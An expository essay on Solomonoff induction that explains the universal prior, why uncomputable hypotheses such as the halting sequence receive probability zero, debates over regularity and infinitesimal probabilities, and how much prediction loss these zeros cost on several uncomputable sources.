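# Zero-Probability Hypotheses and the Limits of Solomonoff Induction for Decision-Making

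## Programs, priors and expected utility

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict future data from past data. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous a few years later. The theory represents any record of observations as a string of 0s and 1s. It treats each computer program that could have printed the string as a possible explanation, and gives shorter programs more probability. Its advocates present it as an ideal standard for inductive reasoning because its predictions eventually become accurate on any pattern that a computer can generate.

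People use probabilities to choose between actions as well as to make predictions. The usual rule for choosing multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by what is at stake if it is true. A hypothesis with a probability of exactly zero therefore has no effect on the decision, however high the stakes, while one with a probability of one in a trillion can determine the decision if the stakes are high enough. Solomonoff's theory assigns zero to explanations that no program can express and tiny positive probabilities to very long programs.

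### Programs and their limits

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows step by step. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined this precisely using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a paper tape, following a finite table of rules. An infinite sequence of digits is computable if some such machine goes on printing its digits forever. Turing's first example was the sequence 010101…, which a machine with four internal states can print. The digits of π are also computable. Every finite string is computable because a program can contain the string and print it, so only infinite sequences can be uncomputable. Turing also described a universal machine that, given the description of any other machine, prints whatever that machine would print.

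The halting problem is the task of telling, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that a program H could. Then a programmer could write a second program, G, that applies H to G's own text, then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". Either way H is wrong about G, so H cannot exist. (Turing's own proof concerned the closely related task of telling whether a machine will go on printing digits forever.) Running a program and watching it is at best a partial substitute, because a program that has not stopped after a billion steps may still stop later.

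Programs are finite strings, so they are countable, meaning that we can list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. No such list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any list of these sequences, we can construct a new one whose nth digit is the opposite of the nth digit of the nth sequence. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so the list is incomplete. There are therefore far more infinite sequences than programs, and almost all of the sequences have no program that prints them. One example is the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it does not, because a program that printed it would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

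The computable sequences are countable, although the same diagonal argument might seem to show that they are not. Turing saw that a list of them exists but that no program can produce it, because such a program would have to separate the programs that print forever from those that get stuck. The sequence built by flipping digits along the diagonal of that list is therefore not computable, so its absence from the list is no contradiction.

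### Building the universal prior

Solomonoff's starting probabilities, the universal prior M, come from a universal machine fed with coin flips. The machine reads its input in one direction and writes its output in one direction, never erasing what it has written. If the input consists of fair coin flips, the chance that it begins with a particular program p of length ℓ(p) bits is 2 to the minus ℓ(p), so a ten-bit program turns up with probability 1/1024. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

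$$M(x)=\sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers only the minimal programs for x. A program is minimal if it makes the output begin with x and no shorter prefix of it does. Without this restriction, the sum would count some sequences of coin flips twice. For example, if the input 101 produces x, then so do 1010 and 1011, but the 1/8 for 101 already includes their probability.

Prediction is then a matter of conditioning. Having seen x, the probability that y comes next is

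$$M(y\mid x)=\frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

which is the share of the coin-flip probability behind x that also leads on to y.

There is a second way to write M, and it is the more useful one for thinking about hypotheses. Every input that makes the universal machine print anything has two parts: a code that picks out some machine, and the bits which that machine then reads. No code is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where the code ends. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, group the terms of the sum by their codes and obtain a weighted mixture:

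$$M(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),\qquad w_i=2^{-\text{length of code } i}$$

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i, reading its own coin flips, prints output beginning with x. Each νᵢ is a hypothesis about where the data come from. A machine that ignores its input and prints zeros represents the hypothesis that the data are all zeros. A machine that copies its input to its output represents the hypothesis of a fair coin, so the mixture includes random hypotheses as well as deterministic ones. Earlier work had shown that the coin-flip and mixture definitions agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that the two definitions yield exactly the same set of priors, apart from the value assigned to the empty string.

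Authors differ over the exact weights. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* adds up the probabilities of all the codes for a hypothesis, whereas the more common version counts only the shortest code. In both versions, a hypothesis with an n-bit code has a weight of at least 2⁻ⁿ.

Most of the theory depends on an inequality that follows from the mixture form. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term, and M(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every i. This property, called dominance, means that M gives the data at least a fixed fraction, wᵢ, of the probability that hypothesis νᵢ gives it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that dominance, rather than the preference for short programs, makes M's predictions reliable in the long run.

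### A small example

Suppose a mixture has only three hypotheses. "All zeros" has weight 1/4, "alternating bits, starting with 0" has weight 1/8, and "fair coin" has weight 1/8. The remaining weight of 1/2 is unassigned, leaving room for other programs. The data are 0000. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the data, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new weights add up to 1.

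| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of 0000 | Product | Weight after 0000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1/4 | 1 | 32/128 | 32/33 ≈ 0.970 |
| Alternating bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/128 | 1/33 ≈ 0.030 |

The second bit rules out the alternating hypothesis, which predicted a 1. Each further zero halves the coin hypothesis's weight relative to "all zeros". The probability that the fifth bit is 0 is 32/33 × 1 + 1/33 × 1/2 = 65/66, or about 98.5 per cent. Dividing the mixture's probability for 00000 by its probability for 0000 gives the same figure.

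If the fifth bit were 1, the probability of "all zeros" would fall to zero and the coin would be the only hypothesis left in the example. The full prior M would still include others. The example leaves half of the prior weight unassigned, and some of that half belongs to programs such as "print four zeros and then ones forever", which fit 0000 perfectly but start with a lower weight because they are longer.

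### Missing probability, and why no program computes M

M is a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that it can lose probability as a string is extended. Some programs print x and then nothing more, either because they stop or because they keep running without printing. Their probability counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Wood and colleagues show that M loses some probability after every string. For each program that prints x and continues, there is a slightly longer one that runs the first until it has printed as many bits as x contains, and then stops. The extra length is a constant plus the number of bits needed to state the length of x, and this sets a minimum on the fraction lost.

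One repair is to rescale the predictions for 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to 1. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes another, which is to discard the programs that do not print forever. Some authors prefer to keep the gap and interpret it as the probability that the data end. Sterkenburg finds this reading awkward, because the framework is supposed to be able to encode any possibility in the data string, including the possibility that the data end.

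A deeper defect of M is that no program can compute it. We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ prints x. The total never falls, but we can't compute how far it is from M(x), because a program that has not yet printed x may still do so, and the undecidability of the halting problem means we can't always rule that out.

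A short argument, whose central idea Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, proves that no program can compute M's predictions. Suppose one could. Then another program could print, at each step, a bit whose probability under M is at most 1/2 (or at most 0.6, to leave room for rounding). M's probability for the first n bits of this sequence would shrink towards zero as n grows. But because a program prints the sequence, it is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, and by dominance M's probability for its first n bits can never fall below that hypothesis's positive weight. This is a contradiction, so no program computes M's predictions.

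### The choice of universal machine

All the lengths so far depend on which of infinitely many universal machines is used, and the choice can matter a great deal. Given any universal machine and any hypothesis, we can build a new machine that outputs the hypothesis if its first input bit is 1 and runs the old machine on the remaining bits if it is 0. The hypothesis now has a weight of at least 1/2. If the old programs needed a thousand-bit prefix instead of the single 0, their weights would fall by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Sterkenburg notes that for a given sequence the ratio between the probabilities from two such priors can be anything.

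Two facts limit how much the choice of universal machine matters. First, if a computable process generates the data, the predictions from every version of M approach the true probabilities with probability 1, though the theory gives no general bound on how long this takes. Second, any universal machine can imitate any other by adding a prefix of fixed length to the other's programs, so the choice of machine affects how small a hypothesis's weight is, but not whether it is positive.

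### Expected utility as a sum

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. The expected utility of an option a, after data x, is the sum over hypotheses of probability times utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_i P(h_i\mid x)\,u(a,h_i)$$

Here u(a, hᵢ) is the utility of option a if hypothesis hᵢ is true, averaged over chance events if hᵢ involves any. In the example above, consider a bet after 0000 that wins 1 unit if the next bit is 0 and loses 10 if it is 1. The bet is worth 1 under "all zeros" and −4.5 under "fair coin", so its expected utility is 32/33 − 4.5/33, or about 0.83, and it is worth taking. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 10, the expected utility is about −0.53 and the bet is not worth taking. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the larger loss reverses the decision, even though it can occur only under "fair coin", which has about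 a 3 per cent chance of being true.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the expected utility is a sum of infinitely many terms, and it has a finite value only if the running totals approach a single finite number. Suppose that the nth hypothesis has probability 2⁻ⁿ and that an option yields n units of utility if that hypothesis is true. The running totals are 0.5, 1, 1.375, 1.625, 1.78 and so on, approaching 2. The sum converges even though the utilities have no upper limit, because the probabilities shrink faster than the utilities grow.

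Now let the option yield 2ⁿ units instead:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac18\cdot 8+\cdots=1+1+1+\cdots$$

The running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and they eventually exceed every finite number. The same series arises in the St Petersburg game, which goes back to a problem Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units if that takes n tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that every prize in the game is finite and that three times out of four the player wins no more than 4. The expected utility is still greater than any finite amount.

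Such a sum is of little use for comparing options, because adding one unit to every prize makes the game plainly better but leaves its infinite expected utility unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that any option with a positive probability of leading to the game, however small, also has infinite expected utility. If some prizes are losses, as in −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, the running total of the expected utility can alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so the sum is neither finite nor infinite. The universal prior is vulnerable to these problems because a short program can output an enormous number, so the stakes that programs describe can grow much faster than their weights shrink.

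The prior alone determines which hypotheses get a probability of zero. Bayes's rule multiplies a hypothesis's old weight, so one that starts at zero stays there whatever the data and never contributes to an expected utility. A separate question is whether someone making a choice may ignore hypotheses with a very small but nonzero prior probability. In the St Petersburg series, the hypotheses after the twentieth have a combined probability of less than one in a million, but leaving them out changes the value of the game from infinity to 20.

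## Why uncomputable hypotheses get probability zero

Solomonoff induction gives uncomputable hypotheses probability zero in different senses, depending on the kind of hypothesis. A hypothesis can be a single infinite sequence of observations, such as the halting sequence, whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it does not. It can also be a probability law, such as the fair coin, which allows many sequences and assigns a probability to every finite string. M gives every finite string a positive probability, but the probability it gives to longer and longer initial segments of an uncomputable sequence approaches zero. An uncomputable law has no weight in the mixture.

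### Sequences, laws and finite strings

The fair coin is one of the hypotheses in M, with some weight w, and it gives every string of n bits probability 2⁻ⁿ. By dominance, M gives each of these strings probability at least w × 2⁻ⁿ. Anything an observer can record in finite time is a finite string, so no possible record has probability zero under M, even if an uncomputable process produced it.

The probability of an infinite sequence is the limit of M's probability for its first n bits as n grows. This limit exists because the probability cannot rise as bits are added. It equals the chance that the universal machine, given coin flips as input, prints exactly this infinite sequence. By dominance, the limit is at least the weight of any program that prints the sequence. The proof below shows that the limit is zero when no such program exists.

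The probability can approach zero slowly. A program can print the first n digits of the halting sequence from just two numbers, n and the number k of the first n programs that stop. It runs all n programs in parallel until k have stopped, and the rest never will. Writing down n and k takes roughly 2 log₂ n bits, or about 40 bits when n is a million. Allowing for some overhead, M's probability for the first n digits stays above 1/n³ for all large n. By comparison, M gives most strings of a million coin flips a probability not far from 2 to the minus one million.

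A law is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any string as accurately as we like. The mixture has one term for each machine, so a law has a weight only if some machine, fed with coin flips, produces strings with the probabilities that the law states. Such a machine exists for every computable law but for no uncomputable one. The reason is that we can approximate each term of the mixture from below by running its machine on more and more inputs. If the law never loses probability, its probabilities for the 2ⁿ strings of length n add up to 1, so subtracting the lower bounds for all the other strings from 1 gives an upper bound for the remaining one. The two bounds converge, so a program can calculate the probability. *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* states that a probability measure that is approximable from below is also computable. The law for a coin whose chance of landing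 heads is an uncomputable number therefore has no weight in M, and neither does a physical theory that contains a random process governed by such a number.

### The proof for infinite sequences

If M's probability for the first n bits of an infinite sequence X tends to a limit q greater than 0, then some program prints X.

Choose a rational number r that is less than q but more than q/2. Since 2r is greater than q, M's probabilities for the beginnings of X eventually drop below 2r. Let x be a beginning of X for which this has happened. The two possible extensions of x satisfy

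$$M(x0)+M(x1)\le M(x)<2r$$

so they cannot both have a probability above r. The correct extension does have a probability above r, because the probabilities along X never fall below q. A program can therefore find the next bit of X by approximating M(x0) and M(x1) from below until one of the two totals passes r. The total for the correct extension must pass r eventually, and the other total never will. The program prints the bit it has found, adds it to x and repeats the step, and in this way it prints the whole of X. Hence a sequence with a positive limit is computable, and an uncomputable sequence has a limit of zero.

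If q is 0.3, for example, r could be 0.2. Once M's probability for the beginning of X has fallen to 0.38, the correct extension has probability at least 0.3, which leaves at most 0.08 for the wrong one. The program must contain r and the starting string x. The proof gives no method for finding them, but both are finite, so such a program exists.

Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues (2013), in *Randomness and Semi-measures*, prove the theorem this way for every semimeasure that can be approximated from below, including M. Rumyantsev and Shen (2013), in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects*, give a shorter version and credit the result to a 1956 paper by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro. According to *On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes* (2024), the four wanted to know whether a randomized machine can do anything that a deterministic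 machine cannot. They considered coins with any probability p of landing heads and found that if p is computable, a machine with access to the coin flips can enumerate nothing more than a deterministic machine can. An uncomputable p would make a difference, because a machine could estimate its digits by counting heads.

*Probabilistic Computability and Choice* (2013) describes the 1956 theorem as an early predecessor of one that Gerald Sacks published in 1963. Sacks considered programs that can read an infinite random sequence while they run. According to Hölzl and Porter's *Degrees of Randomized Computability* (2019), he proved that if the random sequences that allow a program to compute X have positive total probability, then X is computable without them.

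### Random data and uncomputable laws

An infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable. Each infinite sequence has probability zero, and only countably many are computable, so the probability that the coin produces a computable one is also zero. The law of the fair coin, however, is computable and has a short program, so it has substantial weight in M. M cannot predict individual tosses, but its predictions approach the correct probability of 1/2. Giving the coin's actual sequence probability zero does not worsen these predictions, because the fair-coin law has positive weight and describes the coin as well as anything can.

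Conversely, a law can be uncomputable even if every sequence it allows is computable. Suppose we pick a program by tossing coins, and the data are all zeros if the program stops and all ones if it never stops. The probability of zeros is the number written Ω, which no program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy, so the law is uncomputable and has no weight. Rumyantsev and Shen mention that a machine can generate a law of this kind if it can change what it has already written, but the universal machine behind M cannot erase its output.

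| Source of the data | Weight of the law in M | The sequence it produces | Limiting probability of that sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | positive | computable | positive |
| Fair coin | positive | uncomputable, with probability 1 | zero |
| Zeros with probability Ω, otherwise ones | none | computable | positive |
| The halting sequence | none | uncomputable | zero |

M also gives a positive probability to the general claim that the data, continued forever, form an uncomputable sequence. The probability is at least the weight of the fair coin. Each uncomputable sequence has probability zero, but there are uncountably many of them, and uncountably many zeros need not add up to zero. (In the same way, a dart has no chance of hitting any exact point on a board, but it still lands somewhere.)

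Some large groups of uncomputable sequences do have a total probability of zero. Hölzl and Porter call a group negligible if no program supplied with random bits has a positive chance of producing a member. One example is the group of sequences from which a program could compute a consistent and complete extension of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. This group includes every sequence that lets a program solve the halting problem. M therefore gives probability zero to the claim that the data contain a full solution to the halting problem, in whatever code, as the answers of a halting oracle would.

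### Uncomputable members of the mixture

M does give weight to some hypotheses whose probabilities no program can compute. Consider a machine that uses coin flips to pick a program, runs that program, and prints zeros forever if it stops. The probability that the machine prints a zero is Ω, which, like M, can be approximated from below but not computed. If the chosen program never stops, the machine prints nothing, so it defines a semimeasure rather than a full probability law. To complete the law, the machine would have to print ones whenever the chosen program never stops, but no algorithm can identify every program that never stops.

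M itself is another such hypothesis. The universal machine is on the list of machines, so M has a positive weight in its own mixture. This is consistent with giving uncomputable hypotheses no weight if "uncomputable hypotheses" means claims about the data that no program can reproduce. A program supplied with coin flips can produce data with exactly the probabilities that M assigns, even though no program can calculate those probabilities.

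The theory admits these semimeasures because the class of computable laws does not contain a universal member. M gives every computable sequence a positive limiting probability, but as Bienvenu and colleagues point out, no computable law does, because the diagonal argument against a computable M applies to any computable law. Levin (2010), in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, a translation of his 1971 dissertation, obtained a universal member by widening the class to everything approximable from below. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, explains that M belongs to this wider class and dominates every semimeasure in it.

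Sterkenburg questions whether the wider class is worth having. A mixture of the computable laws alone is also uncomputable, but it loses no probability, and its assumption that a computable law generates the data seems more natural to him. Both mixtures give zero probability to the same infinite sequences. The theorem of Bienvenu and colleagues covers every semimeasure in the wider class, so the additional members do not give any uncomputable sequence a positive limiting probability.

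### Why every prior has zeros

Every prior over the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, not only Solomonoff's, gives probability zero to almost all of them. If at most one hypothesis in a set can be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. So at most one can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have a probability above 1/3, and in general fewer than n can have a probability above 1/n. Every positive probability is above 1/n for some n, so we can list all the hypotheses with positive probability by starting with those above 1/2, then adding those above 1/3, and so on. The list may be infinite, but it is countable. There are uncountably many infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so all but countably many of them have probability zero.

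The argument does not determine which sequences get probability zero. A prior that divides its probability equally between M and the halting sequence gives that sequence a probability of 1/2 and obeys all the rules of probability, although we cannot approximate it from below as we can M. Priors built on machines more powerful than Turing machines give positive probability to many uncomputable sequences. Each of these priors still gives probability zero to uncountably many sequences.

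Computability is thus one way of choosing a countable set of hypotheses to favour, and it needs a defence. Sterkenburg describes the restriction as an inductive assumption, a substantive guess about the world built into the prior. It could rest on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that nature is computable, but he considers this hard to evaluate. He also cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who said that, as far as he knew, the limits on what statisticians can compute do not apply to nature. Another defence is that people can only carry out computable methods, so a prior that covers the computable hypotheses covers every rival method of prediction they could use. That is a reason to care about the computable hypotheses, but it gives no evidence that the others are false.

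Giving an exact hypothesis probability zero matters less when close approximations to it have positive probability. Suppose a prior spreads probability evenly over all possible biases of a coin, from 0 to 1. Each exact bias has probability zero, but every interval of biases has positive probability, and as tosses accumulate, the probability concentrates in ever narrower intervals around the true bias. M can likewise approach an uncomputable bias through computable ones. The halting sequence has no such approximation, because a computable sequence that matches it for a million digits must differ from it later.

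### Evidence cannot raise a zero

Bayes's rule updates a hypothesis's probability by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, however well it predicts the data. A hypothesis with a very small prior probability can still become probable. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ predicts each bit with certainty, and its main rival is a fair coin with a weight of 1/8. Each correct prediction doubles the ratio of the first hypothesis's probability to the coin's. The two are level after 997 correct predictions, and after another ten the first hypothesis is about a thousand times more probable than the coin. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point using log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a claim's probability to that of its negation. Each piece of evidence adds a finite amount to the log odds, but a probability of zero corresponds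 to log odds of minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can change it.

### Regularity and Cromwell's rule

Many philosophers and statisticians think that only impossible claims should have probability zero. Philosophers call this principle regularity, and statisticians call a similar one Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Supporters of regularity include Rudolf Carnap, John Kemeny, Abner Shimony, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms.

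Assigning probability zero to a possible hypothesis causes problems for betting as well as for learning. Suppose someone does this and is offered a bet that costs them everything they own if the hypothesis is true and pays nothing if it is false. The bet has an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing it, so expected utility theory implies that they should be indifferent to a bet they can lose but cannot win.

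M satisfies regularity for finite strings but not for all infinite sequences, and the counting argument shows that no prior with real-number probabilities can do so. M does avoid a related problem. In *Believing the Unbelievable*, Earman observes that the standard rules for learning from evidence break down when the evidence had probability zero, because Bayes's rule then divides by zero. He finds that the usual repairs bring only temporary relief. This situation never arises for someone who reasons with M, because M gives every finite record a positive probability.

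Some philosophers reject regularity and deny that a probability of zero means impossibility. Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that a mathematical model of belief can distinguish possible from impossible events without giving them different numbers. One way is to use conditional probabilities. Two infinite sequences of coin flips each have an unconditional probability of zero, but given that one of them has occurred, each may have a conditional probability of 1/2, while an impossible event would still have zero. Easwaran, Bruno de Finetti and Alan Hájek have also suggested using the fact that one event can include another. If heads on every toss is possible, that event strictly includes the impossible event, which contains no outcomes. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, grants that all three proposals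 rank possible events above impossible ones, but offers a counterexample to argue that they get other comparisons wrong. Even if the proposals succeed, expected utility still multiplies each utility by an unconditional probability, so a hypothesis with probability zero has no influence on the choice.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Lewis and Skyrms proposed to keep regularity by enlarging the set of numbers that can serve as probabilities. The hyperreal numbers include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If each uncomputable sequence has an infinitesimal probability, the counting argument no longer applies, because no infinitesimal is greater than 1/n for any ordinary whole number n. Mancosu and Massas say recent infinitesimal theories of probability revived the debate over regularity, and they name Timothy Williamson, Easwaran and Hájek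 among the critics.

One objection is that the problem returns for larger sets of possibilities. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that, if there are enough possibilities, no regular assignment exists, even with hyperreal values. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, disputes the importance of such proofs, arguing that we can choose a system of hyperreals large enough for the possibilities in question. His reply seems sufficient for Solomonoff induction, because the set of infinite binary sequences has a fixed size and a large enough system of hyperreals can cover it.

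Williamson argues from symmetry that a fair coin has probability zero of landing heads on every toss of an infinite series, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. Let p be this probability. For every toss to land heads, the first must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the later ones. The later tosses are themselves an infinite series, so Williamson argues that the probability of heads on all of them should also be p. Then p = p/2, so p = 0. Critics reply that the two events are not exactly alike, since one consists of the other plus an additional toss. Anyone who accepts this reply must give different probabilities to all-heads series that differ only in when they start. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* extends the difficulty to space, where moving a set of possible outcomes can change its regular probability even if its shape stays the same, and concludes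 that physical laws that are the same at all places and times could not determine regular chances.

Bayes's rule imposes a further limitation in Solomonoff's setting. Suppose we give the halting sequence an infinitesimal prior probability ε and distribute the rest according to M. After any finite string x, the sequence's new probability is at most ε divided by a positive real number close to M(x). That is still infinitesimal, so no finite record could raise it to even one in a trillion. The infinitesimal does answer the betting argument, because the bet that can only lose now has an expected utility slightly below zero. But with finite stakes, an infinitesimal probability contributes only an infinitesimal amount to expected utility, so it can affect the choice between two options only when their expected utilities are otherwise equal or differ by an infinitesimal.

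## What the zeros cost in prediction

Since no evidence can raise a probability of zero, someone who reasons with M can never come to believe that an uncomputable law governs the data. Critics use two thought experiments to argue that this is a defect in the theory. Defenders reply that it does little harm to M's predictions. We can calculate the harm for several uncomputable sources.

### An alien box and a constant of nature

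The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that an alien civilisation contacts Earth and announces that some fundamental laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens offer to sell sealed boxes that work as halting oracles, devices that correctly determine whether any given program ever stops. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people want to buy a box, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its programmers gave it a universal prior, under which halting oracles have probability zero, so it concludes that the sample has answered every question correctly by chance. No amount of evidence could change that conclusion, even though people would eventually accept the aliens' claim.

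In the other thought experiment, physicists find a theory that explains all the laws of nature except for the value of one number, such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. They work out many of its binary digits and notice that these seem to match the halting sequence, for some natural way of listing programs. They can confirm a 1 by running the corresponding program until it stops, and some of the 0s by proving that the program runs forever. After thousands of matches, the obvious hypothesis is that the constant encodes the halting sequence, but its probability is still zero because it has no weight in M.

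### Competing with methods of prediction

Dai (2009) raised the problem again on a mailing list in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, replied that Solomonoff's prior does not assume a computable universe and is meant to do at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to the data. Someone who believes in uncomputable physics still has to reason their way to predictions, and if that reasoning is computable, it is one of the hypotheses in M. On this view, the hypotheses are methods of prediction, so M can compete with a method even if it contains no description of the world the method's user believes in.

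Log loss makes the claim precise. If a predictor gives probability p to the bit that then occurs, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 if p is 1, 1 bit if p is 1/2 and about 6.6 bits if p is 1/100. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the losses add, and M's total loss on a string x is −log₂ M(x).

Now take any rival predictor that has weight w in M and gives the string probability ν(x). By dominance, M(x) ≥ wν(x), and taking logarithms gives

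$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 \nu(x)\;-\;\log_2 w$$

The left side is M's total loss, and the first term on the right is the rival's. M's regret, the difference between the two, is therefore at most −log₂ w. Sterkenburg proves this for mixtures in general and points out that it holds on every sequence, whether or not a computable process generated the data. Rescaling M's predictions so that they add up to 1 can only reduce the loss.

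Any program that calculates a probability for the next bit has a weight in M, because we can turn it into a program that generates data by using coin flips to choose each bit with the calculated probability. This conversion adds a fixed number of bits to the program's length. If the new program is 100 bits long, its weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it can beat M by at most 100 bits in total, however long the data are. Over a million predictions, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bits each.

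The rival may gain most of this advantage early. Suppose its program contains the first 80 digits of some patternless data and gives every later digit a probability of 1/2. It predicts the 80 digits with certainty, while M's loss on them is likely to be close to 80 bits. After that, the bound allows the rival's lead to grow by only about 20 more bits, however long the data continue.

### The cost in three uncomputable cases

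The regret bound compares M with predictors that a program could run. To measure how much the missing hypotheses would have improved prediction, we can compare M with a predictor that uses the true law's probabilities, even though no program could calculate them.

Consider first a coin whose chance of landing heads is an uncomputable number θ. One of the computable methods in M starts by treating all biases as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2), a formula known as Laplace's rule. Under this method every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely, and so is every arrangement of a given number of heads. A particular string with k heads therefore has probability

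$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

The true law gives the same string probability θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Dividing the true law's probability by that of Laplace's rule gives

$$(n+1)\times\binom{n}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$$

which is n+1 times the true probability of getting exactly k heads. Even for the most likely value of k, that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio grows no faster than √n. Its logarithm is about half of log₂ n. For a million tosses this comes to about 10 bits, plus a constant for the weight of Laplace's rule in M.

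*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows more generally that if the law contains d unknown numbers, the expected extra loss for methods of this kind is about d/2 times log n under mild conditions. The coin has one unknown number, which gives half of log n. For M this is an upper limit. Knowing θ to within about 1/√n is enough to predict n tosses well, and this takes only the first ½ log₂ n binary digits of θ. For some uncomputable biases, such as those whose digits follow the halting sequence, a program can store these digits in compressed form, so the loss is smaller.

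M's excess loss is larger on the halting sequence itself. A predictor that knew the sequence would have no loss, so all of M's loss counts as excess. The first n digits can be described in only about 2 log₂ n bits, or 40 bits for a million digits, because knowing how many of the first n programs halt is enough to determine every digit. This result goes back to *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong* (Barzdiņš, 1968). It applies to every computably enumerable set, meaning a set whose members some program can list, though perhaps in no useful order. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states Barzdiņš's lemma that, given n, log n bits plus a constant are enough to describe which of the first n numbers belong to the set.

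According to Barmpalias and Li's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computably Enumerable Sets*, Barzdiņš also observed that 2 log n bits are enough if the description has to specify n as well. Kummer (1994) showed in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* that this figure is the best possible for such sets in general. M's loss is smaller because M(x) counts every program whose output begins with x, including programs that go on to print more digits. We can therefore round n up to the next power of two, 2ᵐ, and use a program that contains m and a count of how many of the first 2ᵐ programs stop. For a million digits, m is 20, and the two numbers take about 30 bits instead of 40. The fixed part of the program adds a constant.

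This total loss is very small. Whenever M gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss on that digit is at least 1 bit. Someone who always guessed the digit M favoured would therefore make at most about 30 plus the constant mistakes in the first million digits.

No computable predictor can match M's loss on every sequence of this type. Daylight and colleagues report a further part of Barzdiņš's lemma, which implies that for some computably enumerable sets, descriptions that a program can unpack within a time limit must grow in proportion to n, whatever the computable limit. A computable predictor with a low loss would provide a shorter description that unpacks within such a limit, so every computable predictor's loss on these sets also grows in proportion to n. M's loss can grow only like log n because M is uncomputable.

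Of the three cases, M's loss is largest on the halting probability Ω, also known as Chaitin's constant. Calude and Dinneen note in *Exact Approximations of Omega Numbers* that the digits of any such number form an algorithmically random sequence. Barmpalias and Li define this to mean that, for some constant c, no self-delimiting program shorter than n − c bits outputs the first n digits. On such a sequence, M's loss over n digits stays within a constant of n, as it does on typical coin tosses.

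| Source of the data | M's extra loss over n digits | For a million digits |
|---|---|---|
| Coin with an uncomputable bias | at most about ½ log₂ n | 10 bits |
| Halting sequence | at most about log₂ n, plus smaller terms | 30 bits |
| Chaitin's constant | about n | 1,000,000 bits |

*(Fixed overheads omitted.)*

Ω and the halting sequence contain much the same information, but Ω has no redundancy. Given the first 20 digits of Ω, we can run all programs in parallel until the combined probability of those that have stopped reaches the number given by these digits. Any program of up to 20 bits that has not stopped by then never will, because its probability would push the total above Ω. There can be about a million programs of this length or shorter, so from 20 digits of Ω we can work out whether each of about a million programs halts.

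Although M's loss on Ω is large, someone who correctly believes that the data are the digits of Ω has no advantage over M, because they don't know the next digit. According to Calude and Dinneen, in general at most finitely many digits of Ω can be computed exactly. Someone who had worked out 40 digits could predict those 40 but would have to guess the rest.

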